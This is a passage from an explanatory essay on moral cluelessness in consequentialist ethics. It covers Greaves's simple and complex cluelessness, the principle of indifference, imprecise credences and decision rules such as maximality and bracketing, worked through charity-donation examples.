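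An objectivist can still say that prescribing A is wrong but that nobody could reasonably blame Jill. Feldman warns that even blame does not follow expected value exactly. He imagines a careful doctor who checks his calculations twice and still gets the wrong answer because a burst of solar radiation made his calculator malfunction. The doctor has failed to maximise expected value, but he isn't to blame.

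### Are expected values easier to know?

Feldman has a more serious objection to the subjective criterion. People turn to expected value because they cannot find out which act would actually be best, but Feldman thinks expected value is harder to find. To find an act's actual value, we need to know only its consequences and how good they are, whereas finding its expected value by the formula requires knowing every outcome it might have, how good each one would be and how probable each one is.

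A real doctor would also have far more than three options. Feldman found a website listing at least 24,000 prescription drugs available in the United States, which makes about 288 million possible pairs. Each prescription might be followed by thousands of histories. In one Feldman describes, the patient takes an aspirin, loses the bottle and switches to Tylenol. He feels so much better the next morning that he and his wife conceive a child, who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. One of the child's victims would otherwise have become even worse than Hitler. Jill has no idea what number to assign to this history, and may never have had an opinion about how likely it is.

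Feldman argues that if defenders of the subjective criterion can say that rough guesses will do, so can defenders of the objective criterion. He concludes that anyone who rejects the objective criterion as impractical should not expect to do better with expected value.

Greaves replies that we can know which act has the higher expected value without knowing the expected value of either. Suppose Jill expects the rest of history to be worth *R*, whichever drug she prescribes. The expected value of A is then 80 + *R*, and that of B is −450 + *R*. The difference is 530 whatever *R* is, so Jill does not need to know *R*. Hájek gives an everyday example. We know that waiting until after rush hour reduces the expected duration of a drive across a city, even if we don't know how long the drive will take.

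Even with this reply, Jill would have to make 999,999 comparisons to find the best of a million prescriptions. But comparing actual consequences would take just as many, and she could not leave out the rest of history, because two acts with equally good prospects in the distant future can still turn out very differently, as in the random walk. So Greaves's shortcut gives the subjective criterion a practical advantage, provided the agent has good reason to treat *R* as the same for both acts. It is not obvious that Jill does, since John can have children only if he lives.

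### Is there a fact about what would have happened?

The objective criterion has its own problem, unrelated to knowledge. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, imagines someone who helps an old lady across the street when he could have gone to the pub. To judge his act objectively, we have to compare its consequences with those of going to the pub. But he never went, so strictly speaking his going there has no consequences. We must instead ask what would have happened if he had gone, and Hájek doubts that there is any fact about this.

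Suppose first that the world contains genuine chance, and that somebody would have tossed a coin soon after the man arrived. It isn't true that the coin would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails, because it might have landed either way. Hájek thinks it plausible that chance also affects which sperm fertilises an egg. If so, there is no fact about who the next child would have been, let alone who would have lived after that.

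Hájek does not think that determinism restores the missing facts either. The man could have gone to the pub in many slightly different ways. If he had arrived 17 milliseconds after a certain second, his descendants might have been saints, and if he had arrived a millisecond later, they might have been tyrants. The option of going to the pub is therefore too vague to determine a history. We could compare exact arrival times instead, but nobody can choose to arrive at one millisecond and not the next. Hájek calls this the problem of clumsiness.

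Even the man's exact movements would not determine the future, which also depends on the state of everything else. Greaves could answer that we should hold everything else as it actually was. Hájek replies that in a deterministic world the man could have gone to the pub only if some law of nature or the whole past had been different, and he sees no fact about exactly how either would have differed.

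Other philosophers believe that for every act not done, one complete history would have followed, and they can say that we merely don't know what it is. Hájek objects that nothing seems to make it true that a particular history would have followed. If we predict that a coin will land heads, we can toss it and see. But if nobody ever tosses it, no event occurs that could make it true that it would have landed heads.

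If Hájek is right, not even an omniscient being could carry out the full-information test on the objective criterion as Greaves states it. The test requires a description of the future that would follow each act, and for the act not done there would be no such future. The agent would have no answer to find, so neither more information nor better judgment would help. The drug case is less vulnerable because it is natural to think that John would have recovered if Jill had prescribed B. Hájek allows that common sense supports such claims about the near future, though he doubts most of them himself.

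He recommends replacing "what would have happened" with objective chances. Even if the man stays away from the pub, the chance that a coin tossed there would land heads, given that he goes, is ½. An act is then objectively right if no alternative has a higher average value, with each possible outcome weighted by its chance. This also explains why it would be wrong to connect a doomsday device to a fair coin. There is a ½ chance that billions of people would die, even though we cannot truly say that they would.

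With this repair, we can run the test again by describing every possible future and its chance. The repaired criterion still differs from the subjective one. If the chemistry of the drugs already determines that B will cure John, the chance of a cure given B is 1, however unsure Jill is.

### From the future to the agent's credences

The subjective criterion avoids Hájek's problem about acts not done, because a person can have credences about what would happen if she did something even if she never does it. It also doesn't require Jill to know which drug is the cure. She already has the credences she needs and only has to do the arithmetic.

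Under a subjective criterion, the donor deciding whether to give $3,000 for bednets would not need to know what the surviving children will do or who their descendants will be. But she would need credences about how her gift might affect, say, the size of a population two centuries from now, and she may not have any. As Hájek points out, the difficulty then lies in her state of mind rather than in unpredictable events in the world. If her credences are missing or too imprecise to rank giving against not giving, there may be no fact about which is subjectively better.

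If the commuter thinks each unforeseen effect of helping the old woman is as likely to be good as bad, those effects add nothing to the expected value of helping. Helping then has an expected value one unit higher than walking on, even though it has only a 50.4% chance of turning out better. She can rely on that one-unit difference only if she is justified in holding such evenly balanced credences.

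## Greaves on simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves thinks the commuter is justified in treating the unforeseen effects of helping the old woman as evenly balanced, but she does not think the donor with $3,000 can treat the effects of her gift this way. She explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of ignorance about long-run effects. In simple cluelessness, every story favouring one act has an equally plausible counterpart favouring the other. In complex cluelessness, specific reasons favour each act, and there is no agreed way to weigh them.

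### How unforeseeable effects drop out

One of the distant effects Greaves considers is a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. The commuter's choice could make the difference to whether this dictator exists in two ways:

- *H*: the dictator exists if she helps the old woman, but not if she walks on.
- *W*: the dictator exists if she walks on, but not if she helps.

Let *D* be the difference the dictator makes to the value of history, which is a large negative number. If *H* is true, helping is worse than walking on by the size of *D*. If *W* is true, it is better by the same amount. The possibility of the dictator therefore contributes the following to EV(help) − EV(walk on):

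Cr(*H*) × *D* + Cr(*W*) × (−*D*) = [Cr(*H*) − Cr(*W*)] × *D*

The commuter has no more reason to believe *H* than *W*. If her credences in them are equal, the bracket is zero, and so is the whole contribution, however terrible the dictator would be. The same goes for every other unforeseeable effect, so only the foreseeable effects determine which act has the higher expected value.

For example, suppose *D* is −10 million units and the commuter has a credence of one in a million in each hypothesis. The two terms are −10 and +10, which cancel, so helping keeps its advantage of one unit. But this requires the two credences to be nearly equal. If her credence in *H* rose to 1.2 in a million, the terms would be −12 and +10, and the net loss of two units would outweigh the one-unit benefit of helping.

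Greaves counts an effect as "foreseeable" if we have clear overall reason to think that one act makes it more likely than the other does, even if it is very unlikely either way. The old woman probably won't be hit by a car whether or not the commuter helps her. But if having someone beside her makes an accident a little less likely, that reduction in risk is a foreseeable effect and counts in favour of helping.

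### The principle of indifference

Lenman objects that the commuter has not justified her equal credences. Another commuter might be sure that either *H* or *W* is true and have a credence of 0.9 in *H*, while admitting that he has no reason to favour *H*. To call him irrational, we need a principle that his credences violate.

The obvious candidate is the principle of indifference. Let Q₁, Q₂ and so on up to Qₙ be propositions of which no two can be true together, and suppose a person has no more evidence for any of them than for any other. Let Q be the proposition that one of them is true. According to the principle, any credences it is rational for this person to have will satisfy

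Cr(Qᵢ | Q) = Cr(Qⱼ | Q)

for every *i* and *j*. With two propositions, each gets ½, so the second commuter's 0.9 is a mistake.

The principle of indifference can give conflicting credences, because we can usually divide up the possibilities in more than one way. Greaves imagines that someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and all we know is that each book has a cover of a single colour. The book is either red or not red, and we have no evidence about which, so the principle seems to require a credence of ½ that it is red. But we could also say that the book is red, green, blue, yellow or some other colour. We have no evidence that favours any of these five possibilities, so the principle now seems to require a credence of ⅕ that it is red.

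Insisting on the two-way division doesn't help, because the book is also either green or not green, and either blue or not blue. If red, green and blue each get ½, our credences in three mutually exclusive colours add up to 1½, which is impossible.

Someone might reply that these divisions are artificial and that we should apply the principle only to natural ones. Greaves thinks this may be an adequate answer for the book. A list of all the colours is no more natural than the other divisions, since we have no basis for deciding whether to count turquoise separately from blue and green, so the principle may not apply. But she points out that some quantities have several natural measures. Speed and time, for example, both seem natural ways to measure a car journey. Suppose a car covered 60 miles at a steady speed somewhere between 30 and 60 miles per hour. If we spread our credence evenly over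 the speeds, the probability that it went faster than 45 is ½. The journey must have taken between 60 and 120 minutes, and a car going faster than 45 takes less than 80. If we spread our credence evenly over the times, the probability is therefore ⅓.

Because of puzzles like these, many philosophers have given up the principle. They think we can criticise someone's credences for conflicting with observed frequencies or with knowledge of how a mechanism works, but not for favouring one possibility without a reason. Lenman concludes that the argument from equal credences fails, which would leave the commuter as clueless about expected value as she is about actual results.

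### A restricted principle

Greaves accepts that the principle of indifference is false if it covers every way of dividing up the possibilities. She argues that this doesn't rule out a narrower version, since almost any true principle is a special case of some false generalisation. In her coin example, any credence in heads other than ½ seems arbitrary.

Her other example is medical trials. To get from a trial's results to a credence about the next patient, we also need a prior, the credences we held before seeing the results. Greaves says that the standard procedure is to start with a "flat" or "uninformative" prior, and that this is an indifference principle under another name.

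A small calculation shows how much can depend on the prior. Suppose a trial has ten patients and eight recover. With a flat prior over the possible recovery rates, our credence that the next patient will recover should be:

(8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 75%

Now take a man who was deeply pessimistic from the start, as though he had already watched 88 other patients fail to recover, although he had seen nothing of the kind. After the same trial, his credence is:

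(8 + 1)/(98 + 2) = 9%

If we reject all reasoning from indifference, we can't call this man's pessimism unreasonable. Greaves adds that we would also have no grounds for following a doctor's advice about which treatments are likely to help. Since we do follow such advice, she thinks none of us really rejects all reasoning from indifference.

This is a good argument against giving up the principle entirely, but it is weaker in the commuter's case. In medicine, data can correct for a bad prior. If 800 patients out of 1,000 recover, the flat prior leads to an estimate of about 80% and the pessimist's prior to about 73%, and a bigger trial would bring the two even closer. The commuter will never have any data about 22nd-century dictators. A flat prior also has the same problem as in the car example, because a prior that is flat over recovery rates is not flat over the odds of recovery.

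The better defence is that the commuter's possibilities come in pairs. The book example caused trouble because we could split "not red" into several colours while leaving "red" whole. If we split *H* by the country the dictator will rule, we can split *W* the same way, and each part of *H* will still have a partner in *W*. However finely we divide the stories, swapping "helps" and "walks on" turns each one into another that is just as plausible. Greaves finds it intuitively clear that we should give such exact counterparts equal credence.

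Greaves admits that nobody has yet worked out how to state the restricted principle for most of the cases that matter. She thinks we can recognise some good cases without it, though recognising them may itself require uncodifiable judgment. If she is right about the commuter, Lenman's argument does not carry over to the subjective criterion, at least for delayed journeys and altered conceptions.

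### Reasons on both sides

The stories can be paired only when we have nothing specific to say about where an act will lead. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse*, illustrate the contrast with a café customer who has received a dollar too little in change. Going back to the counter will change who exists in the future, but nobody can give a reason to think the change will be for the better or for the worse. A decision that increases economic growth is different, because people have detailed arguments about what growth tends to do.

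Greaves calls the second sort of case complex. An agent faces complex cluelessness about two acts when three conditions hold:

1. She has some reason to think the first act's unforeseeable effects will tend, in a systematic way, to be much better than the second's.
2. She also has some reason to think the second act's will tend to be much better than the first's.
3. It is unclear how she should weigh these reasons against each other.

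Greaves concedes that the phrases "some reasons" and "systematic tendencies" are not very precise, and she uses examples to clarify them, mainly the donor's choice about bednets.

### The effects of a bednet

In slides on the topic, Greaves used the then-current estimate that giving $3,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation saves the life of one child under five. If the child gains 60 years of healthy life, each year costs $50, which is very cheap.

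The evaluators' calculation has since become more thorough. In a talk to students, Greaves (2020) compared two analyses by GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. The 2012 analysis counted little besides the deaths of young children. By 2020, GiveWell also included non-fatal malaria, stillbirths, other diseases and savings on treatment. It weighed these benefits against the immunity that people lose when they catch malaria less often and mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide. Greaves applauds these additions but thinks they add only slightly to what we know, because the analysis still covers almost nothing about later generations.

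Saving a child affects the size of the population. It adds one person for the next 60 years or so, and that person will probably have children. But when fewer children die, parents tend to have fewer, so the population could end up smaller. Greaves thinks the expected effect is unlikely to be exactly zero, and humanity may last for thousands of generations. If the gift changes the size of each generation by an average of only a tenth of a person for 1,000 generations, the difference is 100 lives. At 60 years each, that is 6,000 years of life, compared with the 60 years counted in the calculation.

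The donor doesn't know whether this large effect is good or bad. To find out, she would have to know whether the population will grow or shrink and whether a larger population is better, which is partly a question of value. Greaves says that a larger population might raise or lower economic growth, the chances of peace and the risk of human extinction.

We can see how much depends on this by making up some credences. Suppose the change in population is worth 6,000 years of life if it is good and −6,000 if it is bad. The donor has a credence of 0.6 that her gift will increase the population, and an independent credence of 0.6 that a larger population is better. The effect is good if the population grows and larger is better, or if it shrinks and larger is worse:

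(0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.52

The probability that a larger population is bad is 0.48, so the expected value of the population effect is (0.52 − 0.48) × 6,000 = 240 years. Adding the 60 years for the child gives a total of 300. Suppose the donor then reads a persuasive article about overpopulation, and her credence that a larger population is better falls from 0.52 to 0.48. The expected value of the population effect becomes −240, and the total becomes −180. The gift now looks harmful, though the estimate of how many deaths the nets prevent has not changed.

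Bednets may also have political effects. Greaves cites Emily Clough's worry that when outsiders pay for front-line health services, governments in poor countries may provide less healthcare and their citizens may demand less of it. This effect does not depend on children surviving, since foreign money could cause it even if the nets prevented no malaria.

### Why these reasons do not pair off

We would construct a mirror image of Clough's story by swapping the two acts. In the original, giving nets may weaken the demand for public healthcare, because people already have help from abroad. In the swapped version, *not* giving nets may weaken the demand for the same reason, which makes no sense because people would not have that help.

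One argument on the other side is that parents who are not nursing sick children may have more time for politics. But this is a separate argument about different causes, and it need not be exactly as strong as Clough's. Greaves likewise argues that the case for thinking the world overpopulated is not simply the reverse of the case for thinking it underpopulated.

One might still apply the principle of indifference at a more general level. The donor has reasons on both sides and can't tell which are stronger, so perhaps she should be 50% confident that the unforeseeable effects are good. Greaves replies that the symmetry disappears once we look at what the reasons are. No plausible principle requires us to be 50% confident of a claim whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive. A juror who has heard inconclusive evidence of guilt doesn't have to think that guilt and innocence are equally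 likely.

Even a 50% credence in each outcome would not by itself make the effects cancel out in expectation. If the good outcome is worth 6,000 years and the bad one −4,000, equal credences give an expected gain of 1,000 years. The amounts had to match in the commuter's case because both stories involved the same dictator, but they need not match in the donor's.

### Does the distinction hold?

Yim (2019) argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. The commuter's case may be complex too. Old women may tell their grandchildren about kind strangers, and research might show that children who hear such stories grow up more charitable and more sympathetic to effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources people give. Some of those grandchildren might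 then pay for bednets, so the commuter would have to worry about everything the donor worries about.

This story has no convincing mirror image either, since the old woman's grandchildren would have to become more charitable because nobody helped her. Critics in online discussions go further and claim to find such asymmetries in any realistic choice. Of two similar chairs, one will be nearer to a conversation or look slightly more likely to have splinters. Even if the commuter is only choosing between helping on a Monday and on a Tuesday, people may use social media more on one of those days, so news of her kindness could spread further. Unlike Greaves, these critics think the commuter's situation differs from the donor's in degree rather than in kind.

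Calling the grandchildren's story far-fetched is not enough to dismiss it, because the earlier calculation showed that a tiny difference between two credences can matter if enough is at stake.

A better reply is that the distinction applies to sources of cluelessness, as Greaves introduces it, and one act can have sources of both kinds. Stopping to help delays traffic and so changes who is conceived. It may also give an old woman a story to tell. Yim's example shows that the second source can be complex, but each story about the effects of delayed traffic is still matched by an equally plausible opposite story. Greaves's answer to Lenman still holds because his argument rested on effects like those of delayed traffic.

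Some of the other asymmetries are foreseeable in Greaves's broad sense. If seeing a kind act makes people slightly kinder, and the overall direction of that effect is clear, the effect is another small reason to help. Likewise, the splinters are a small reason to take the other chair. Complex cluelessness remains only where the reasons conflict and no overall direction is clear, as when the grandchildren's generosity affects the population.

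But this reply leaves a problem. Greaves presents helping the old woman as one of the good cases for indifference, and Yim seems right that this is not true of the whole act. How much that matters depends on numbers nobody knows. Suppose that stopping to help has a one in ten million chance of producing a donor who saves ten children, and that the population effect of saving each child has an expected value somewhere between −240 and +240 years, as in the bednet calculation. The commuter's act then has an uncertain expected effect of up to about two hours of life in either direction, which could easily matter more than help across a road. If the chance is one in a billion, the effect is little more than a minute. It is therefore harder to show that the commuter can ignore her act's possible effects through the grandchildren than its effects on traffic, which she can ignore.

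### Everyday decisions

Greaves raises a doubt about her account of complex cluelessness. Her three conditions also seem to fit a government deciding whether to go to war or whether to raise taxes to pay for schools and hospitals, and a person deciding which job to accept, whether to have children or whether to give up caffeine. In each case there are good arguments on both sides and no standard method of weighing them. If the conditions explain why would-be donors feel clueless, people should feel clueless about these decisions too.

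People can usually make decisions even when the arguments are inconclusive. Someone choosing between a secure job near her parents and a riskier one abroad may worry about the choice, but she generally makes it and gets on with her life. Greaves thinks that a person who froze in every such case would have something close to an illness. Most of us accept that a decision may be somewhat arbitrary, or may rest on what Greaves calls "sensible judgment".

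She suggests that donors who hold back because of cluelessness may be overreacting to the same ordinary arbitrariness, or that something other than the three conditions may explain what troubles them.

Greaves suggests that cluelessness is especially galling for donors because they make an optional sacrifice whose whole point is to do as much good as possible. Importance alone cannot explain the difference, because wars and careers are important too. A person who takes the wrong job at least gets paid, whereas a donor might give up $3,000 and make the world worse. Feedback may also matter, since an employee will know a good deal about whether her job suits her within a year or two, but a donor will never find out how her gift affected the population of the 23rd century.

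Our calm about everyday choices is also only weak evidence that they are free of the problem. A person choosing a job usually thinks about the next few years and the people close to her. Greaves notes that someone who cares only about her own family can still face reasons she doesn't know how to weigh, but she has fewer effects to consider than an impartial consequentialist. A finance minister may feel at ease with a tax policy only because he never asks how it will affect the population in 300 years. If he did ask, he would face the same problem as the donor.

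The donor still has to do something with her $3,000. Greaves considers a sceptic who would tell her to settle on some credences, by whatever means, and then choose by expected value. On this view, the choice between 0.6 and 0.4 is up to her, and she has no rational ground for discomfort once she has made it. Greaves allows that the sceptic may be right. But if the donor's evidence does not favour 0.6 over 0.4, she may be rationally required to have imprecise credences instead of settling on either.

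## Choosing without precise probabilities

A person has imprecise credences if representing her beliefs takes more than one probability function. Each function in the set assigns a precise probability to every possibility she considers. Greaves suggests that when the evidence does not favour some of these functions over others, a rational person stays neutral and keeps them all. The donor's credence that her gift will be good in the long run would then be a range, such as 0.45 to 0.55.

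Having such a range is different from being half confident. Someone who is half confident that a coin will land heads should accept any small bet on heads at better than even odds, but someone whose credence runs from 0.45 to 0.55 may have no view about such a bet if the odds are only slightly better than even. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) explains the difference using the economist Frank Knight's terms. We face risk when our evidence supports precise probabilities, and uncertainty when our ignorance is too deep for that.

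### A worked example

Suppose act A has a certain benefit of 10 and a long-run effect worth either +1,000 or −1,000. Let *p* be the probability that the long-run effect is good. Act B has no effects of either kind, so we can give it a value of zero. The difference in expected value is:

EV(A) − EV(B) = 10 + 1,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) = 10 + 1,000(2*p* − 1)

A has the higher expected value only if *p* is above 0.495. If one unit is six years of healthy life, A matches the earlier figures for the donor's gift, and B corresponds to keeping the money.

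If *p* is exactly 0.5, A is better by 10. But suppose the donor's evidence allows any value of *p* from 0.45 to 0.55. The difference is −90 at one end of the range and +110 at the other, so some of the functions in her set favour giving and others favour keeping the money.

She can't conclude that she should probably give just because A wins on more than half of the range. That inference treats the values of *p* as equally likely, which amounts to having a precise credence about which function is right. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) agree with an earlier remark by Mogensen and Thorstad that this borders on incoherence. If a precise credence about the world would be arbitrary, so would one about the functions.

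### Three rules for a set of probabilities

The subjective criterion assumes a single credence function. Greaves considers three ways of extending it to a set of functions.

| Rule | Which acts are permissible | Verdict in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | An act is permissible if no alternative has a higher expected value on all the functions. | A and B are both permissible. |
| Restrictive | An act is permissible if no alternative has a higher expected value on any of the functions. | Neither is permissible. |
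| Supervaluational | An act is determinately permissible if no alternative has a higher expected value on any of the functions. It is determinately impermissible if, on each function, some alternative has a higher expected value. Otherwise its status is indeterminate. | The status of both is indeterminate. |

The archived manuscript of Greaves's paper has "all" where the table has "any" in the first condition of the supervaluational rule. With "all", A and B would both be determinately permissible, as they are under the liberal rule. But Greaves then says that the status of each option is indeterminate, which fits only "any", so "all" seems to be a slip.

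Greaves doubts that the liberal rule captures what troubles the donor. In an old story, Buridan's ass starves because it has two equally good options and no reason to prefer either. Most people in its position would pick one without worrying. If giving and keeping the money are both simply permissible, the donor should be just as relaxed.

Under the restrictive rule, whatever the donor does is wrong. This would surprise consequentialists, who usually think their theory always leaves a permissible option. But familiar moral dilemmas are painful because each option involves something terrible, such as a killing, and neither buying bednets nor keeping her savings does. If all we can say about two options is that both are wrong, Greaves thinks the donor may as well pick one arbitrarily, as she could under the liberal rule.

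The supervaluational rule takes its name from a theory of vague words. A man with thinning hair is bald on some reasonable ways of drawing the line and not on others, so it is indeterminate whether he is bald. Similarly, only A is permissible if *p* is 0.55 and only B if *p* is 0.45. The donor wants to do what is permissible, but there is no determinate fact about what that is. She also can't say that the two acts have the same status and pick either one, because on nearly every function one is permissible and the other is not. Greaves considers this the most promising explanation of the donor's discomfort, assuming the discomfort reflects something real, but the explanation does not help the donor decide.

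### Why cluelessness is not a tie

We can tell cluelessness from a tie by making one option slightly better. If the ass's options are equally good and someone adds a handful of hay to one of them, the ass should take the larger meal. But if A's certain benefit is 11 instead of 10, because the nets will give the child six more years of life, the difference in expected value runs from −89 to +111. A is still better on some functions and worse on others, and none of the three rules gives a different result. A would be better on every function in the set only if its certain benefit were more than 100.

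The unforeseen effects of the commuter's choice cancel out in expectation, so a benefit of one unit is enough to decide it, but a benefit of ten units is not enough to decide the donor's choice, even if it is raised to eleven.

Because of this insensitivity to small improvements, a series of permissible choices can leave the donor worse off. Suppose she has arranged to make the improved gift, worth 11 for certain plus the long-run effect. Somebody offers to cancel it, which would leave her with B, and then offers her the original gift, worth only 10 for certain. The liberal rule permits each change on its own. Yet if she accepts both, she ends up with something certain to be one unit worse than what she started with.

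Kollin and colleagues answer with what Wlodek Rabinowicz calls "wise choice". The donor should consider whole plans and rule out any plan that leads to a worse result than another she could carry out. She may cancel the improved gift and keep her money, but she may not then make the original gift. This avoids the loss, but it makes her options now depend partly on what she turned down earlier, which is slightly odd for a theory concerned only with future consequences.

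### Mogensen's argument about charity rankings

Mogensen uses the liberal rule, which he calls the maximality rule, to question a ranking that many effective altruists take for granted. The Make-A-Wish Foundation arranges treats for critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. Peter Singer has argued that anyone trying to do the most good would give to the Against Malaria Foundation instead, because saving a life is better than making a wish come true. Mogensen replies that this holds only if everything else is equal. His argument has three premises:

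1. On any reasonable probability function, long-run effects account for almost all of the difference in expected value between the two gifts.
2. Our evidence about these effects is so ambiguous that a rational person's set will include at least one function on which the gift to Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value.
3. A rational person prefers one act to another only if it has a higher expected value on every function in her set.

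It follows that someone who cares only about the impartial good need not prefer giving to the Against Malaria Foundation over giving to Make-A-Wish, or the reverse.

To support the first premise, Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. On that estimate, a change in the risk of one in ten million billion matters as much as one life. Nobody can rule out that giving away bednets raises or lowers the risk by that much.

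To support the second premise, he cites studies that disagree about whether lower birth rates fully offset the lives saved. A larger population may invent more but also wipe out more species.

Mogensen admits that he cannot prove the second premise and relies largely on intuition. The result in the worked example depends on this premise. If *p* could be anything from 0.50 to 0.55, A would be better by between 10 and 110, and the maximality rule would require the donor to give. She is free to keep her money only if the range extends below 0.495. Mogensen also argues only that we cannot rule out the maximality rule, not that it is correct. He is inclined to believe the usual charity rankings but does not know how to defend them without understating our uncertainty.

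One rival to maximality is to choose the act whose lowest expected value is highest. A's lowest expected value is −90, while B's is always zero, so this rule favours keeping the money. Mogensen objects that rationality surely does not require us to act as if the worst estimate were correct.

The verdict also depends on using B as the baseline. The donor does not know how good history will be if she keeps her money, and we set B's value at zero only to measure A against it. If we set A's value at zero instead, B's value would range from −110 to +90, and the same rule would favour giving.

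### The case for settling on one number

Greaves's sceptic says that the donor should settle on precise credences. Greaves distinguishes two versions of this orthodox view. In one, the evidence allows more than one credence function, so a donor who settles on *p* = 0.50 may give while another with the same evidence settles on *p* = 0.49 and keeps her money. Giving is better by 10 on the first donor's credences and worse by 10 on the second's, and neither has made a mistake. In the other, rationality requires one particular function, but people may be unable to tell which. A donor who cannot tell is still clueless, now about which credences she should have.

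The best reason for settling on a precise probability is that it prevents some foolish combinations of choices. Mogensen discusses an example from Adam Elga. Suppose we offer a woman two bets on tomorrow's weather, one straight after the other. The first pays her $15 if it stays dry and costs her $10 if it rains. The second pays her $15 if it rains and costs her $10 if it stays dry. If she accepts both, she gains $5 whatever the weather. But if her credence in rain runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value of each bet runs from −$2.50 to +$7.50, so the maximality rule permits her to refuse both and miss out on a sure $5.

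With a precise credence, she could not reject both bets, because rejecting the first makes sense only if her credence in rain is at least 0.6, and rejecting the second only if it is at most 0.4. This advantage does not help the donor much. It gives the donor a reason to settle on some value of *p* and stick to it, but no reason to choose 0.50 over 0.49.

### Can we improve on maximality?

In August 2026, the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists, held an event on critiques of work by Anthony DiGiovanni (*Cluelessness Critiques Week*, 2026). He argues that we are never justified in preferring one act to another on the basis of its impartial consequences, partly because there are possibilities we are not aware of. The accompanying competition attracted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). The judges, DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, were assessing criticisms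 of views they had defended themselves. They gave prizes to three essays but withheld a further prize of up to $50,000, and the essays did not significantly change their minds.

Elliott Thornley's winning essay is about options that are not best on any function in the set. Greaves observes that some donors respond to cluelessness by hedging and give much less than they otherwise would. Suppose act C is to give half the money, and dividing it costs one unit in fees. C then has an expected value of 4 + 500(2*p* − 1).

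| | *p* = 0.45 | *p* = 0.495 | *p* = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: give everything | −90 | 0 | 110 |
| B: give nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: give half, less the fee | −46 | −1 | 54 |

Whatever *p* is, either A or B is better than C. But neither is better than C on every function, so maximality permits C. Mogensen also discusses a stricter rule, which permits an act only if it is best on at least one function. This rules out C but leaves both A and B. He calls it the liberal rule, although it is different from Greaves's liberal rule.

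The stricter rule could also rule out Make-A-Wish once there are more than two charities to choose from. Suppose that, on some probability function, bednets do harm by causing overpopulation. An effective family-planning programme would then presumably do more good than granting a wish, so Make-A-Wish would not be best on that function either. Mogensen is unsure whether any real programme is reliable enough for this argument to work.

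Clifton's summary of Thornley's essay includes an argument against C that does not rely on the stricter rule. Suppose the donor tosses a fair coin to decide between A and B. The expected value of tossing the coin is halfway between those of A and B, or 5 + 500(2*p* − 1), which is one unit more than C whatever *p* is. Tossing the coin therefore has a higher expected value than giving half on every probability function in her set. If this is right, we can sometimes be justified in preferring one act to another even with imprecise credences.

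Thornley recommends finding and choosing an act that is uniquely best according to at least one probability function. Clifton considers this a very weak reason to choose an act, since the same act may look terrible according to other functions. In the example, A and B both meet Thornley's condition, so the donor can rule out hedging but still cannot decide whether to give. Clifton also doubts that we can identify such acts in practice, and that people with imprecise credences must prefer tossing a coin.

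Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objects that maximality is too sensitive to outliers. If *p* runs from 0.50 to 0.60, A has the higher expected value under every function, by between 10 and 210. If we add a single function with *p* = 0.49, A is no longer preferable at all. Vinding thinks preferences should come in degrees. One formula he suggests, as Clifton describes it, divides the difference between the midpoints of the two acts' expected-value ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. In the worked example, A has a midpoint of 10 and a half-width of 100, while B is fixed at zero, so A is preferable to degree 10/100, or 0.1. The extra unit of benefit raises the degree to 0.11, so this measure does respond to small improvements.

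The formula is very sensitive to where the range begins and ends. If *p* runs from 0.44 to 0.54 instead of 0.45 to 0.55, the midpoint for A falls to −10, and B becomes preferable to degree 0.1. Clifton's main worry is that the boundaries of a real person's credences are too fuzzy to pin down. The donor would have to place hers to within a hundredth, and if she could do that, she would have little need for imprecise credences.

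### Setting aside what we are clueless about

Kollin and colleagues try to justify a common reaction to the donor's problem, which is to help the child and stop worrying about what nobody can work out. They call their approach bracketing and develop two versions. Both treat a comparison as determinate if one option is at least as good as the other according to every function in the set.

- In bottom-up bracketing, we look at each beneficiary separately, set aside anyone for whom the comparison is indeterminate, and add up the effects on the rest.
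- In top-down bracketing, we look for the largest groups whose combined welfare we can compare determinately. A group counts only if we could not add anyone else without making the comparison indeterminate. One option ranks above another if it is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one.

To apply bracketing to the worked example, suppose the beneficiaries are the child, who gains 10 from A, and future generations, whom we treat as a single beneficiary. The effect on future generations has an expected value between −100 and +100, so that comparison is indeterminate. In the bottom-up version, we set them aside and consider only the child, so the donor should give. In the top-down version, the largest group we can compare determinately is the child alone, because adding future generations gives a range from −90 to +110, so the donor should again give. For the same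 reason, both versions favour the Against Malaria Foundation over Make-A-Wish.

This result depends on treating future generations as a single beneficiary. Suppose instead that a good long-run effect would benefit people in the north by 1,000, while a bad one would harm people in the south by 1,000. A then has an expected value between 450 and 550 for the northerners and between −550 and −450 for the southerners. Both comparisons are determinate, so in the bottom-up version we set nobody aside, and the total still ranges from −90 to +110. In the top-down version, there are two largest groups. One, the child and the northerners, favours giving, and the other, the child and the southerners, favours keeping the money. Neither version helps the donor decide whether to give.

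DiGiovanni raises a similar worry in his comments as a judge. Giving to the Against Malaria Foundation seems to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we do not know whether the good outweighs the bad. Kollin and colleagues suggest we might treat regions of space and time as the beneficiaries, partly because our acts affect who will exist. This may give clearer verdicts, but it is hard to see why a region should matter morally except for the sake of the people in it.

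### A better total, and one person's complaint

Bottom-up bracketing can recommend an option that produces less good whatever happens. In a case from Kollin and colleagues, retold here with farmers, two policies would give three people different benefits depending on whether the year is wet or dry. We have no idea which is more likely, so the probability of a wet year could be anything from 0 to 1.

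| | Ann | Ben | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X, wet year | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Policy X, dry year | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Policy Y, wet year | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Policy Y, dry year | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

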